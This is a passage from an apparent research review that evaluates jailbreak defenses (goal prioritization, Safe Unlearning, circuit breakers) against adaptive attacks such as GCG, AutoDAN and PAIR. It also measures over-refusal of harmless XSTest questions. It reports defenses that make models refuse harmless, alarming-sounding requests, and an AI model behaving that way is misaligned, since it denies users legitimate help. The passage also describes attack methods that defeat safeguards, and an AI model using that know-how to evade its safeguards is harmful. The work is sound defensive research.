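To find out what the training had removed, the researchers looked at the probabilities of individual tokens in a sample answer to a question that was not in the training data, about sneaking into a movie theater. Undefended Vicuna gave over 99% of the tokens a probability above 0.001. After Safe Unlearning, almost every specific tip had become improbable, including using a fake ID, which had also come up in training, and bringing a fake camera, which had not.

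Unlearning also made some harmless-looking wording improbable, including the word "interesting" as a description of sneaking in and the stock phrase that introduces a list of methods. The researchers read all 100 harmful answers to the *GPTFUZZER* questions and found the same pattern in Vicuna and Mistral, although its strength varied.

Stock phrases are the simplest explanation of how the effect could spread. Answers about bombs and theft have few facts in common, but both may begin by agreeing to help and announcing a list. If training makes that opening unlikely after a harmful question, it affects answers on every harmful topic. Answers can also share practical steps. Advice about blending in appeared in a training answer about stealing from a charity and in an answer to a new question about a robbery. In the robbery answer, unlearning reduced the probability of the word the researchers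 tracked from 0.941 to about 3 in 100 billion.

Shared openings can't be the whole explanation, because prefilling would have defeated the training if it had affected only those. Changes in the middle of an answer are harder to interpret. The tip about a fake camera was new, but it began with the same three words as the tip about a fake ID, so it was more familiar than it looks. A clearer case is a question about celebrating other people's suffering, where the probability of the word "suffering" in the answer dropped from 0.998 to 0.00004.

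How much unlearning changed a word's probability also depended on context. For a new question about how to throw a friend's phone in a river and blame someone else, the probability that "Here" would introduce the list of suggestions fell from 0.42 to about one in 100 billion. In an answer about odd Christmas traditions, the probability of "Here" at a similar point fell only from 0.950 to 0.934.

This is good for the model's usefulness, but it complicates the original argument that unlearning would make disguises irrelevant. The model still produces "Here" and a list when the topic is harmless, so it must use something in the text to distinguish harmless cases from harmful ones. The evidence better fits a weaker version of the argument, in which the model still has to recognize harm but can now do so from the answer as well as from the question. A disguise changes the answer much less than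 the question.

Disguising a harmful request can still keep an unlearned model from recognizing it. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) examined the internal states of a small Llama model and found that jailbreaks move its representations of harmful requests closer to those of ordinary ones, so some escape conventional unlearning. The paper's method makes the model forget everything outside one chosen domain, such as medicine. The model then forgets how to answer disguised harmful requests, but it also loses most of the abilities a general chatbot needs.

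### Do harmful answers form a cluster?

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model represents harmful answers in similar ways even when the answers share no words. To check, they collected Vicuna's internal state at the last layer for the final token of each text. They processed the answers without the question so that it couldn't influence the result. Each state is a list of several thousand numbers, so they used t-SNE to plot the states as points in two dimensions.

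Plain harmful questions formed one group on the plot. Adding jailbreak prompts moved the questions into new groups, which would explain why refusal tuning worked so well on plain questions but so badly on disguised ones. Harmful answers formed a group separate from harmless ones. The researchers infer that lowering the probability of a few answers in this group also lowers the probability of the others. The plot for Mistral was similar.

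A t-SNE plot tries to keep points close together if they were close neighbors in the original data. Mathematicians have proved that when the data contains round, well-separated clusters, the plot will show them. But *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that the plot does not always show how strongly the original points were clustered. In one of its examples, the plot has two obvious clusters even though the original points were all nearly the same distance apart. The plot can also hide how far an outlier is from the other points.

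The plot of Vicuna's states is therefore a reason to look for a cluster of harmful answers, but it can't establish how distinct the cluster is. Distances between the original lists of numbers would be better evidence, as would a comparison with harmless answers on the same subjects, such as an explanation of how theaters check tickets. The harmless answers in the plot were responses to harmless questions, so the two groups differed in subject as well as in harmfulness.

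A cluster also doesn't show that training against one harmful answer will affect another. To test that, researchers have to change the model using one kind of harm and test it on the rest. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes such an experiment. The researchers found the weights that matter most for generating one type of harmful answer, pruned them (set them to zero), and tested the model on a type left out of the search. Pruning weights found with any single type substantially reduced harmful answers of the other types.

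The model weights provide similar evidence. In Qwen2.5-14B, the sets of weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, while the overlap between a harmful category and ordinary trivia questions was close to zero. In successive versions of OLMo3-7B, whose developers publish its intermediate training stages, harmful generation gradually became easier to separate from other abilities, especially after preference training. Earlier safety training may therefore partly explain the clustering that the Tsinghua group noticed.

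This is the strongest evidence for the group's explanation, and it came from a different method and different models. An experiment in the opposite direction also supports the explanation. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used unlearning to make models stop refusing requests in one domain, and the models sometimes became less safe in others. The spread was correlated with the overlap between the concepts in the model's internal states.

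### Knowledge or a way of answering?

Research on factual knowledge makes it unlikely that knowledge about one crime disappears along with knowledge about another, despite what the title *From Theft to Bomb-Making* suggests. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues introduced the term "ripple effect" for the way editing one fact in a model affects others that follow from it. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) extended the term in *RippleBench* to any unintended change in related knowledge and measured how far such changes reach.

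Rinberg and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3-8B that had unlearned dangerous biology through one of eight methods, including RMU and circuit breakers. They gave each version about 353,000 multiple-choice questions on topics at increasing distances from the target, taken from Wikipedia. With all eight methods, accuracy fell most near the target and less with distance. Even on the closest neighboring topics, it fell much less than on the original test questions. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts.

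If the Tsinghua effect worked this way, unlearning theft should hardly reduce harmful answers about bombs, which require different facts. But multiple-choice tests measure whether a model still knows a fact, while jailbreak tests measure whether it will write out a harmful answer. A model can stop writing harmful answers on many topics and still keep most of the facts. In the Tsinghua experiments, the models could still answer most harmless questions about related subjects.

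Safe Unlearning most likely weakens a general way of responding to harmful requests, which includes agreeing to help, announcing a list, and continuing with steps that the model represents as harmful. The model may retain most of the facts needed for each topic. "Harmful knowledge" is a misleading name for what spreads to harms absent from training, even under the group's broad definition, although a defense can still be useful if it changes only how a model responds.

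### Where the effect stops

This account also predicts that the effect is weakest for harms with no typical content or form. The limits Zhang and colleagues found in the 2025 study fit that prediction well.

The explanation for bombs and theft, that harmful answers resemble each other, doesn't apply to some harms, such as persuasive falsehoods. A request for a convincing article about an invented event has no fixed answer, because each falsehood needs its own details. The article may also have the same structure and tone as an honest one, so there are few distinctive words or steps for the training to make unlikely.

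Lowering the probability of openly harmful text also gives the model little information about implicit harms such as bias. An openly racist joke contains words that mark it as harmful, but a recommendation that favors one job applicant over another because of ethnicity may contain no objectionable sentences. The bias may show only when someone compares many answers.

The last limit is that unlearning can't handle requests whose harm depends on context or policy. An answer about medicines may be suitable for a nurse but not for a child, or allowed on one company's service but not on another's. The text alone doesn't determine whether the answer is harmful, so unlearning has nothing in it to target. A developer would need to state the policy and have the model apply it, which is closer to goal prioritization.

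Later work also suggests that models produce different harms in different ways. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) proposes separate unlearning methods for dangerous knowledge and toxic language, citing evidence that toxicity arises largely in a model's later layers. This doesn't contradict the pruning results, which concern answers to harmful requests, but it is a reason not to assume that every kind of harm belongs to one cluster.

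The test questions favored the harms that unlearning handles best. The researchers in the 2024 study removed questions from several controversial categories, such as legal opinions, because it was hard to judge whether an answer was safe. They also left out open questions, such as what the model thinks of war. These exclusions were reasonable for a test that needs clear labels, but they mean the rates of 4.4% and 6.9% apply mainly to requests that a model should plainly refuse.

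## What do the defenses cost in helpfulness?

A defense can make a model less helpful by worsening its answers to ordinary questions, making it refuse harmless requests that look harmful, or increasing the computation needed for each answer. The Tsinghua group's own tests show little loss on ordinary questions, except when smaller models are given the goal prioritization prompt. Both methods usually increase refusals of harmless requests, sometimes a lot.

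### Ordinary questions

Zhang and colleagues tested the goal prioritization prompt on 100 harmless questions from AlpacaEval and 80 from VicunaEval, two collections of everyday requests. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the tested model's answer.

| Model | AlpacaEval, no defense | AlpacaEval, with prompt | VicunaEval, no defense | VicunaEval, with prompt |
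|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 92.5% |
| ChatGPT | 97.0% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 87.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 78.0% | 68.0% | 72.5% | 50.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 84.0% | 84.0% | 80.0% | 72.5% |
| Vicuna-33B | 95.0% | 92.0% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 88.0% | 74.0% | 83.8% | 63.8% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 91.0% | 81.0% | 91.3% | 73.8% |

GPT-4 lost almost no helpfulness, while Vicuna-7B went from winning most of its VicunaEval comparisons to winning half. The test may understate GPT-4's loss, because a model that nearly always beats the older model it is compared with could get somewhat worse and still win.

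Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the decline to shorter answers, which may have influenced GPT-4's judgments. On VicunaEval, Vicuna-7B's average answer shrank from 281 words to 199, and Llama2-7B-Chat's shrank from 522 to 231. If GPT-4 favors long answers regardless of quality, some of the measured loss isn't a real loss to users. But Vicuna-13B's win rate fell even though its answers got slightly longer, so length can't explain the whole decline.

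They also suspected that the long prompt is harder for models with a short context limit. On AlpacaEval, a newer Vicuna-7B limited to about 4,000 tokens lost 23 percentage points, while a version that could handle 16,000 lost 11. But on VicunaEval the losses were 22.5 and 20 points, so the longer limit hardly helped there.

Later tests on other small models found much larger losses. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the Tsinghua group, measured the side effects of 11 defenses. With the goal prioritization prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 81% to 8%. Qwen2-7B's fell from 80% to 2%, but Mistral-7B's only from 55% to 48%. The study doesn't explain the two large drops.

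The models can probably still do arithmetic. Llama-3.1 also dropped from 53% to 7% on multiple-choice health questions, which is worse than guessing, since most of them have ten options. Scores that low suggest the model often gave no answer the scoring program could recognize. The prompt requires a two-part response, which may conflict with the format a test requires. Unrecognizable answers would still be a serious problem for a developer whose software has to read the model's output.

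Fine-tuning with goal prioritization avoids most of the loss. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a win rate of 79.0% on AlpacaEval, compared with 80.0% after ordinary tuning on harmless questions, and 85.0% on VicunaEval with either method. The 7-billion-parameter model's win rate was 4.0 points lower than with ordinary tuning on AlpacaEval and 1.2 points lower on VicunaEval. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning over the prompt for developers who can fine-tune their models.

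Safe Unlearning also left general scores almost unchanged. In the 2025 experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared it with other training methods on MT-Bench (conversation) and MMLU (knowledge). The last column of the table below gives the share of XSTest's harmless questions that each model refused.

| Model | Training | MT-Bench | MMLU | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No defense | 6.74 | 67.8 | 4.0% |
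| | Refusal tuning | 6.76 | 67.7 | 4.4% |
| | DPO, small β | 6.95 | 67.6 | 35.6% |
| | RMU | 6.63 | 66.6 | 11.6% |
| | Circuit breakers | 6.79 | 68.1 | 5.2% |
| | Safe Unlearning | 6.78 | 67.4 | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | No defense | 5.53 | 59.7 | 2.8% |
| | Refusal tuning | 5.53 | 59.4 | 5.6% |
| | DPO, small β | 5.74 | 59.0 | 24.4% |
| | RMU | 6.16 | 58.1 | 2.0% |
| | Circuit breakers | 6.18 | 59.7 | 10.0% |
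| | Safe Unlearning | 5.55 | 58.9 | 7.2% |

The results for Qwen2.5 were similar. The largest change was in the 3-billion-parameter model, whose MT-Bench score fell from 6.21 to 6.05. An outside comparison, *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025), measured how several defenses affected usefulness and found that Safe Unlearning degraded performance the least, possibly because its training also made models better at following instructions. The worst-affected defended model in that study lost 29% of its usefulness.

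### Harmless questions that look harmful

The XSTest column shows a loss of helpfulness that the general scores don't reflect. Safe Unlearning raised Llama-3.1's refusals from 10 of the 250 harmless questions to 74, but Mistral's only from 7 to 18.

Circuit breakers, which protected the models about as well, produced 13 refusals from Llama-3.1 and 25 from Mistral. So a model can resist jailbreaks without refusing a large share of alarming but harmless questions. Refusal training alone doesn't explain Llama-3.1's result, since it added just one refusal. The two parts of Safe Unlearning may reinforce each other, because the unlearning loss makes a helpful opening less likely when a question looks harmful, and the refusal loss trains the model to refuse instead. DPO with a small β has the same two effects, and it produced the most refusals on both models. But Mistral's refusals increased only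 modestly after Safe Unlearning, so the combination doesn't always cause severe over-refusal.

The advantage of circuit breakers on Llama-3.1 may be slightly smaller than it looks. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the circuit-breaker models responded to jailbreaks with nonsense more often than models trained with Safe Unlearning. If a model also answered a harmless question with nonsense, that failure might not be counted as a refusal.

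For the goal prioritization prompt, Zhang and colleagues ran XSTest on seven models and compared the results with Self-Reminder.

| Model | No defense | Goal prioritization | Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.2% | 24.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4 | 17.2% | 24.0% | 20.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 42.8% | 35.6% | 71.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 8.4% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| Vicuna-33B | 9.6% | 23.6% | 41.6% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 35.6% | 56.0% | 79.6% |
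| Llama2-13B-Chat | 36.4% | 52.8% | 72.8% |
| Average | 23.9% | 36.3% | 51.4% |

The average combines very different results. Refusals more than quadrupled on Vicuna-13B but fell on Vicuna-7B. The fall may have more to do with the starting point than with the defense, because the undefended Vicuna-7B refused five times as often as the undefended Vicuna-13B. The paper doesn't explain this gap. Llama2-7B-Chat refused more than half of the harmless questions, even though the prompt written for Llama models includes a warning against being too cautious.

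The effect on refusals also varies among newer models. In *SoK*, a review with its own experiments, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the goal prioritization prompt raised refusals, including partial ones, from 2.4% to 7.2% on Qwen3.5-4B and from 8.0% to 17.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. Self-Reminder raised them less on the first model, to 4.8%, and more on the second, to 22.0%. In tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, outright refusals with the goal prioritization prompt rose from 0.8% to 16.4% on Phi-3.5-mini but fell from 8.0% to 5.6% on Qwen2-7B. A developer would have to measure the effect on the particular model.

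Mia and colleagues also had a language model grade the answers to these harmless questions for relevance, quality and helpfulness. With goal prioritization, the average grade fell from 76.4% to 69.6% on Qwen3.5-4B and from 76.0% to 63.2% on Llama-3.1-8B. With Self-Reminder, it rose to 81.6% on Qwen3.5-4B and hardly changed on Llama-3.1-8B, at 75.3%. Llama-3.1-8B therefore had a higher average grade with Self-Reminder than with goal prioritization, even though it refused more often with Self-Reminder.

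Nobody seems to have measured over-refusal for the fine-tuned version of goal prioritization. Zhang and colleagues report XSTest results only for the prompt-based version. The fine-tuned model did answer the question about dating apps with safe advice, but that is only one example. The claim that fine-tuning barely reduces helpfulness therefore applies only to ordinary questions.

### Why general benchmarks miss over-refusal

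According to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), superficial cues such as safety-related keywords often trigger over-refusal. Questions in general benchmarks rarely contain such cues, so a model can answer the questions in MMLU and MT-Bench and still refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer.

With goal prioritization, Phi-3.5-mini's refusals on XSTest rose about twentyfold, but its refusals of ordinary questions from Open Assistant, a collection of real conversations, fell from 2.8% to 2.0%. Averages can also hide refusals of questions that look alarming. If 1 in 100 user questions looks alarming and a model refuses 30% of those, it refuses only 0.3% of all questions for this reason, too few to change most benchmark scores. Llama-3.1's 29.6% refusal rate on XSTest therefore doesn't predict how often a typical user would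 be refused.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that the loss of helpfulness can most affect people who have legitimate questions about medicine, law or mental health and nowhere else to ask them.

Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua also tested the models on harmless questions close to the unlearned topics. They gave GPT-4o harmful questions with their harmful answers and asked it to write harmless questions that drew on similar knowledge. For example, it turned a question about stealing card details at cash machines into one about how the machines work and how banks prevent fraud. After Safe Unlearning, Llama-3.1 gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of the 100 new questions, and Mistral to 99%.

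This is good evidence that the training didn't wipe out whole subjects, but it is weak evidence about over-refusal, because questions about how a city supplies its water or what legal uses a VPN has don't look suspicious. Some are also only loosely related to the harmful topic. One of the two examples Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o paired a question about insider trading with "What is VPN used for?" Llama-3.1's 97% on this check is therefore compatible with its many refusals on XSTest. The model still had the knowledge but often refused when the wording looked harmful.

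### Better judgment or just more refusals?

A defense can reduce jailbreaks by helping a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or simply by making it refuse more of everything. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, tried to separate these effects. They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts both images and text. For each request, they asked the model whether it would comply or refuse and calculated the probability it gave to refusing. They then computed the average shift caused by a defense:

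$$\text{shift} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_{\text{defended}}(\text{refuse} \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p_{\text{undefended}}(\text{refuse} \mid x)\right]$$

Long and colleagues averaged the refusal probabilities separately for harmful and harmless requests, and also measured how far apart the two sets of probabilities were. They call a rise in both averages a "safety shift", whether or not the two sets move apart, and a widening of the gap between them "harmfulness discrimination".

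Safety reminders and safety fine-tuning worked largely by making the model more likely to refuse all requests, whether harmful or harmless. Rewriting the request first, for example by having the model state the user's intention, made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Long and colleagues found the same pattern in a text-only check with Llama-3.1-8B and XSTest. The refusal probabilities used in this analysis are an imperfect guide to behavior, though. Across defenses, the share of harmful requests that the model said it would refuse had a rank correlation of only 0.59 with the share it actually refused.

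Long and colleagues class goal prioritization as a safety reminder but did not test its prompt. The original XSTest results suggest that it both makes models more cautious and helps them distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It raised refusals of harmless questions by an average of 12.4 percentage points, which fits a safety shift. But compared with Self-Reminder, it stopped more jailbreaks on all seven models and refused fewer harmless questions on six of them, a combination that extra caution alone wouldn't produce. The internal thoughts may explain the difference because, like the rewriting methods, they make the model consider what the user wants.

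But stating the user's intention doesn't reliably protect harmless requests. When Mia and colleagues tested Intention Analysis, a defense built on this idea, refusals on XSTest rose from 2.4% to 23.2% on Qwen3.5-4B and from 8.0% to 32.4% on Llama-3.1-8B. Checking every request for bad intentions may lead a model to misjudge harmless ones.

Some newer defenses seem to avoid the tradeoff. *TERM* (2026) compares its defense, which works while the model is generating its answer, with seven others of this kind on three models. On each model, it had the highest average rate of blocked attacks and the lowest rate of over-refusal. Developers' tests of their own methods tend to be favorable, but these results and those for circuit breakers make it hard to argue that extra safety always requires giving up many harmless answers.

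### Can training repair the damage?

Zhang and colleagues say that developers can greatly reduce over-refusal by including in the safety training harmless questions that look harmful. They cite the circuit breakers paper for this claim but did not test it with Safe Unlearning. The retain set in their 2025 experiments was 1,000 ordinary conversations, which give a model little practice with borderline cases. The remedy is plausible because, if that set included borderline questions, the preserving loss would directly reward helpful answers to them.

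Long and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard, a safety dataset that emphasizes refusals. On a benchmark that mixes clearly harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, the model then refused 90% of the harmful requests but answered only 21% of the harmless ones. Adding 5,000 general examples raised the share of harmless requests it answered to 58% but lowered refusals of harmful requests to 76%.

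Borderline questions might work better because they target the mistakes directly. A fair test would need harmless questions very different from those in training, because a model could learn only that a few familiar phrases are safe and still refuse unfamiliar ones.

### Computing cost

The goal prioritization prompt adds roughly 750 to 850 tokens to every request, and developers who are billed by the token would pay for them. In tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the prompt increased the average input for Llama-3.1-8B from 67 tokens to 811.

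The prompt had little effect on speed. On all six models in the study, answers took no longer with it than without it, and on Mistral-7B they took about a fifth less time. A model can process its input tokens together but has to write its output one token at a time, so output length affects speed more than input length does. Even counting their internal thoughts, the defended models wrote less than the undefended ones, so some of the time saved came from shorter answers. By comparison, SmoothLLM, a defense that runs several altered copies of each request, made Llama-3.1-8B take six times as long.

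The fine-tuned version of goal prioritization adds only a short instruction and the internal thoughts. Safe Unlearning adds no text to the input or output, so the finished model takes the same compute to run as the original. Both methods need only hours of training.

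## Do the defenses hold against attackers who adapt, and in other researchers' tests?

Other researchers have found that goal prioritization and Safe Unlearning reduce jailbreaks, though sometimes by much less than the original papers report. It is less clear how well they hold up against a determined attacker who knows the method. The Tsinghua group tried a mild attack of this kind on goal prioritization but did not try one designed for Safe Unlearning. Similar defenses failed when other researchers tested them with stronger attacks.

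### What a convincing test needs

Many tests of jailbreak defenses use a fixed list of attack prompts collected before the defense existed. A low attack success rate (ASR) on such a list shows only that the defense stops those prompts. An attacker can study the defense, change the prompt and try again, so a defense should be judged by the best attack anyone could find, not by the average of the known ones.

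Fixed lists of attack prompts also become easier for newer models to resist. Zhang and colleagues ran their 50 prompts on two versions of GPT-4 without a defense, and the ASR was 48.3% for the June 2023 version and 11.9% for the January 2024 version. OpenAI may have trained the newer model on such prompts, many of which were public, or made it safer in general, but we can't tell which from these results. The goal prioritization prompt lowered the newer model's ASR further, to 0.5%, but the old attacks were already a weak test of that model.

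Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers should test defenses as computer security experts do. They point to earlier work on image classifiers, where variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences. Their standard has three main requirements.

Tests should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Cryptographers have long made this assumption because a secret design rarely stays secret. The attacker's knowledge can change the result. One defense in the study failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95% of the time against one who knew it fully.

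Tests should also give the attacker plenty of computing power. If a cluster of ordinary chips can break a defense in a day, it is not secure in the way good encryption is.

The test should also include several kinds of search, because each can miss weaknesses that another finds. Nasr and colleagues used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of their tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers as a group succeeded every time.

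By this standard, a defense is not robust if even one kind of attack succeeds. If every attack fails, the defense may still have a weakness that nobody has found. A hard search can also make a defense look weaker than it is, by finding harmless answers that the judge wrongly marks as harmful, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

### How demanding were the Tsinghua group's own tests?

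Zhang and colleagues wrote four texts that attacked goal prioritization directly, for example by telling ChatGPT to put users' questions first. Adding these to the usual attacks raised the ASR from 3.6% to 7.8%, still far below the 66.4% without a defense. The rate rose for all eight types of attack, most for role play with several characters, from 5.0% to 16.4%.

The 7.8% appears to be an average over the four texts. The reported rate for role play with a single character is 5.9%. One run of 160 attempts can't produce that rate, since nine successes would be 5.6% and ten would be 6.3%, but 38 successes across four runs would fit. An attacker who tried all four texts would succeed on at least 7.8% of the 1,000 combinations of question and attack. The share could be as high as 31% if each text worked on different combinations.

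This test met the requirement that the attacker know the defense, but it involved little effort. The paper doesn't describe revising the four texts in response to ChatGPT's answers or searching automatically for better ones. The test also covered only one model and only the prompt version of the defense. It shows that simply telling the model to reverse its priorities is not enough to defeat the prompt, but it provides little evidence of how well the prompt would hold against an attacker who keeps trying.

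The researchers also checked whether the defense depends on its exact wording by comparing seven versions of the prompt, replacing one of the examples or rephrasing the instructions. ChatGPT's ASR averaged 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, and Vicuna-13B's averaged 22.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. A developer could therefore change the wording occasionally without losing much protection. This might slow an attacker who had tuned an attack to one version, but the researchers did not test whether such an attack would still work on another.

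Zhang and colleagues' 2025 tests of Safe Unlearning included three automated attacks: GCG, which uses gradients; AutoDAN, which evolves prompts over many rounds; and PAIR, the iterative attack that had the most success after unlearning. Zhang and colleagues call these attacks adaptive. The attacks adjust their prompts to a target model, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe changing them to fit unlearning or state how many attempts each one had. Nasr and colleagues criticize this practice of running a general attack from earlier work unchanged.

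The group's 2024 gradient search aimed only for an answer that began with "Sure", and after Safe Unlearning that opening no longer led reliably to a harmful answer. The search's very low success rates are therefore weak evidence of how the defense would hold up against an attack designed with it in mind.

Although PAIR is a general-purpose attack, it still worked on some new questions, and more attempts might have raised its success rate. The researchers also set the models to give their most probable answer, so an attacker couldn't get extra chances by repeating a prompt, as is normally possible.

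An attacker can also gain by asking about kinds of harm that unlearning handles poorly. When the group ran the gradient attack on 240 questions from AIR-Bench, a collection based on regulations and policy documents, many of the failures involved such harms, which are implicit and context-dependent. The group acknowledges that it lacked the resources to test some attack methods.

Safe Unlearning was tested against more kinds of search than goal prioritization was, but none of those searches used knowledge of the defense. Neither method has passed a test that meets all three requirements.

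### Would stronger attacks break these defenses too?

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that stronger adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defenses, including prompt-based ones and circuit breakers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The study did not test goal prioritization or Safe Unlearning, so it does not show directly that either fails.

Most of the 12 defenses address a different problem, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack a model that is working for another person. Only two, RPO and circuit breakers, are mainly jailbreak defenses.

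The result for circuit breakers is the most worrying for Safe Unlearning. Both methods train a model against harmful answers and rely on the effect generalizing to new harmful answers, and they scored about equally well in the Tsinghua group's tests. Nasr and colleagues then broke circuit breakers on every HarmBench question they tried. Good scores on general attacks didn't predict robustness for circuit breakers, so similar scores are weak evidence that Safe Unlearning is robust.

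The two methods train the model differently, so an attack that works on one might need changes to work on the other. But Safe Unlearning has no known property that would stop such an attack, and PAIR's success suggests that the method has weaknesses attackers could exploit.

For goal prioritization, the closest comparison is RPO, which adds text to the prompt that a computer search has optimized to prevent harmful answers. Two kinds of adaptive attack succeeded against RPO 96% and 98% of the time. Unlike RPO, goal prioritization also makes the model analyze each request, which gives it another chance to notice harm but also gives attackers something else they can try to influence. With Vicuna-7B, the goal prioritization prompt already failed on more than a third of fixed attacks, so it is unlikely to withstand a serious search for attacks on that model. It is unclear how much better the prompt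 would do on a much stronger model.

### Results from a rival defense

The largest outside test of Safe Unlearning comes from Wang and colleagues, who developed JPU, a competing method. JPU repeatedly finds attacks that work on a model, traces the internal connections the attacks use, and trains those connections to produce refusals. To compare defenses, the researchers built 70,000 jailbreak prompts from six attack methods and 50 harmful questions. The table gives each model's ASR on these prompts and the share of harmless XSTest questions it refused.

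| Defense | Llama-2-7B, ASR | Llama-3-8B, ASR | Llama-2-7B, XSTest refusals | Llama-3-8B, XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.15% | 16.43% | 28.80% | 3.20% |
| Safety fine-tuning (RSFT) | 15.20% | 15.10% | 36.42% | 6.00% |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.45% | 15.65% | 27.78% | 5.44% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.15% | 14.80% | 29.78% | 5.56% |
| JPU | 4.44% | 12.20% | 22.40% | 1.60% |

Safe Unlearning reduced successful attacks by about a third on Llama 2 but hardly at all on Llama 3, where ordinary safety fine-tuning did slightly better. An attack success rate of 15.65% on 70,000 prompts for 50 questions means about 219 prompts per question still worked on average.

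These results look much worse than the Tsinghua group's, but the starting points were different. Meta had already trained both models to refuse, so the attacks that still worked on them may be the hardest to stop. Safe Unlearning did better against other attacks in the same study. On Llama 3, it reduced AutoDAN's success rate on one question set from 18.65% to 7.12%, and GCG's from 9.04% to 3.27%.

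The researchers may also have applied the method less strongly than the Tsinghua group that invented it. Their version added about two percentage points to Llama 3's refusals of harmless questions, while the Tsinghua group's added more than 25 points on the similar Llama-3.1. Weaker unlearning would produce both less protection and less over-refusal. Researchers who propose a new method usually choose the settings for the methods they compare it with, and they have little incentive to find the best ones.

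JPU had a further advantage in this test because its training used jailbreak versions of the same 50 questions, while Safe Unlearning doesn't train on jailbreak prompts at all. The gap between the two is therefore a poor guide to how they would compare on new questions. Comparing Safe Unlearning with no defense is more informative because JPU's training doesn't affect that comparison.

Wang and colleagues also suggest why unlearning can fail. In a model trained with Eraser, an older unlearning defense, they identified the weights that mattered most for plain harmful requests and those that mattered most for successful jailbreaks. In the middle layers, these two sets of weights barely overlapped. Training on plain harmful questions may therefore leave the model other ways to produce the same answers. The researchers did not repeat this analysis on a model trained with Safe Unlearning, which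 uses a different loss, but the finding is a reason to doubt that training on plain questions is enough to stop jailbreaks.

### Two benchmarks

The Tsinghua group compared its two methods in *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit of attacks and defenses that it built with researchers from Beihang University. The group ran 13 kinds of attack on Vicuna-7B with 50 harmful questions from HarmBench, and used Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge. The comparison is not independent, but some of its results are unflattering to both methods. The table shows six of the attacks.

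| Attack | What the attacker sees | No defense | Self-Reminder | Goal prioritization | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights | 82% | 12% | 0% | 10% |
| AutoDAN | Output probabilities | 92% | 84% | 74% | 18% |
| PAIR | Answers only | 64% | 18% | 14% | 20% |
| TAP | Answers only | 76% | 36% | 10% | 8% |
| DeepInception | Answers only | 70% | 4% | 0% | 40% |
| Jailbroken | Answers only | 46% | 48% | 18% | 42% |
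| Average of all 13 | | 61.2% | 21.3% | 10.2% | 14.8% |
| XSTest refusals | | 5.2% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 20.0% |

Goal prioritization has the lower average attack success rate, but AutoDAN still succeeded 74% of the time. The other attacks averaged 4.9%. An attacker can choose whichever attack works, so the 74% matters more to anyone relying on the prompt to protect this model. In the test by Maeng and colleagues, a single attack also caused nearly all of the fine-tuned version's failures.

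Safe Unlearning had no failure as large. Its worst results were 42% and 40%. The 40%, for DeepInception, probably overstates the harm because, according to the researchers, the answers counted as successful often contained only a fictional story or repeated the question. The test is small, with each question worth two percentage points in most rows, and it covers a single weak model that follows long prompts poorly.

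The paper doesn't say whether the researchers reran each search with the defense in place or reused prompts they had found on the undefended model. If they reused the prompts, the 0% for GCG shows only that those prompts stopped working once the defense changed the input.

Another result in the same benchmark shows that such a score against known attacks can be a poor guide to how a defense will do against new ones. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta that screens users' inputs, completely stopped all 13 kinds of attack without adding any refusals on XSTest. Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues got past Prompt Guard more than 90% of the time. They used prompt injections instead of jailbreaks, and possibly tested a newer version, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

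*PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest independent benchmark, which covers 49 models, 19 attacks and nine defenses. The benchmark is built on the paper's toolkit, which includes 12 defenses, among them the copy of goal prioritization described above. All attacks that needed a language model used Llama-3.1-8B, and an attack counted as successful only if the judge gave the answer the highest score for harm.

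Defenses typically reduced the attack success rate by a third to a half, far less than the drop of about 95% that goal prioritization achieved on ChatGPT in its original test. The discussion of the results doesn't cover goal prioritization separately, so this range is only a rough guide to its effect. Part of the difference comes from how often attacks succeeded without a defense. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had rates below 3%, which left little to reduce, while DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen3-1.7B had rates above 20%.

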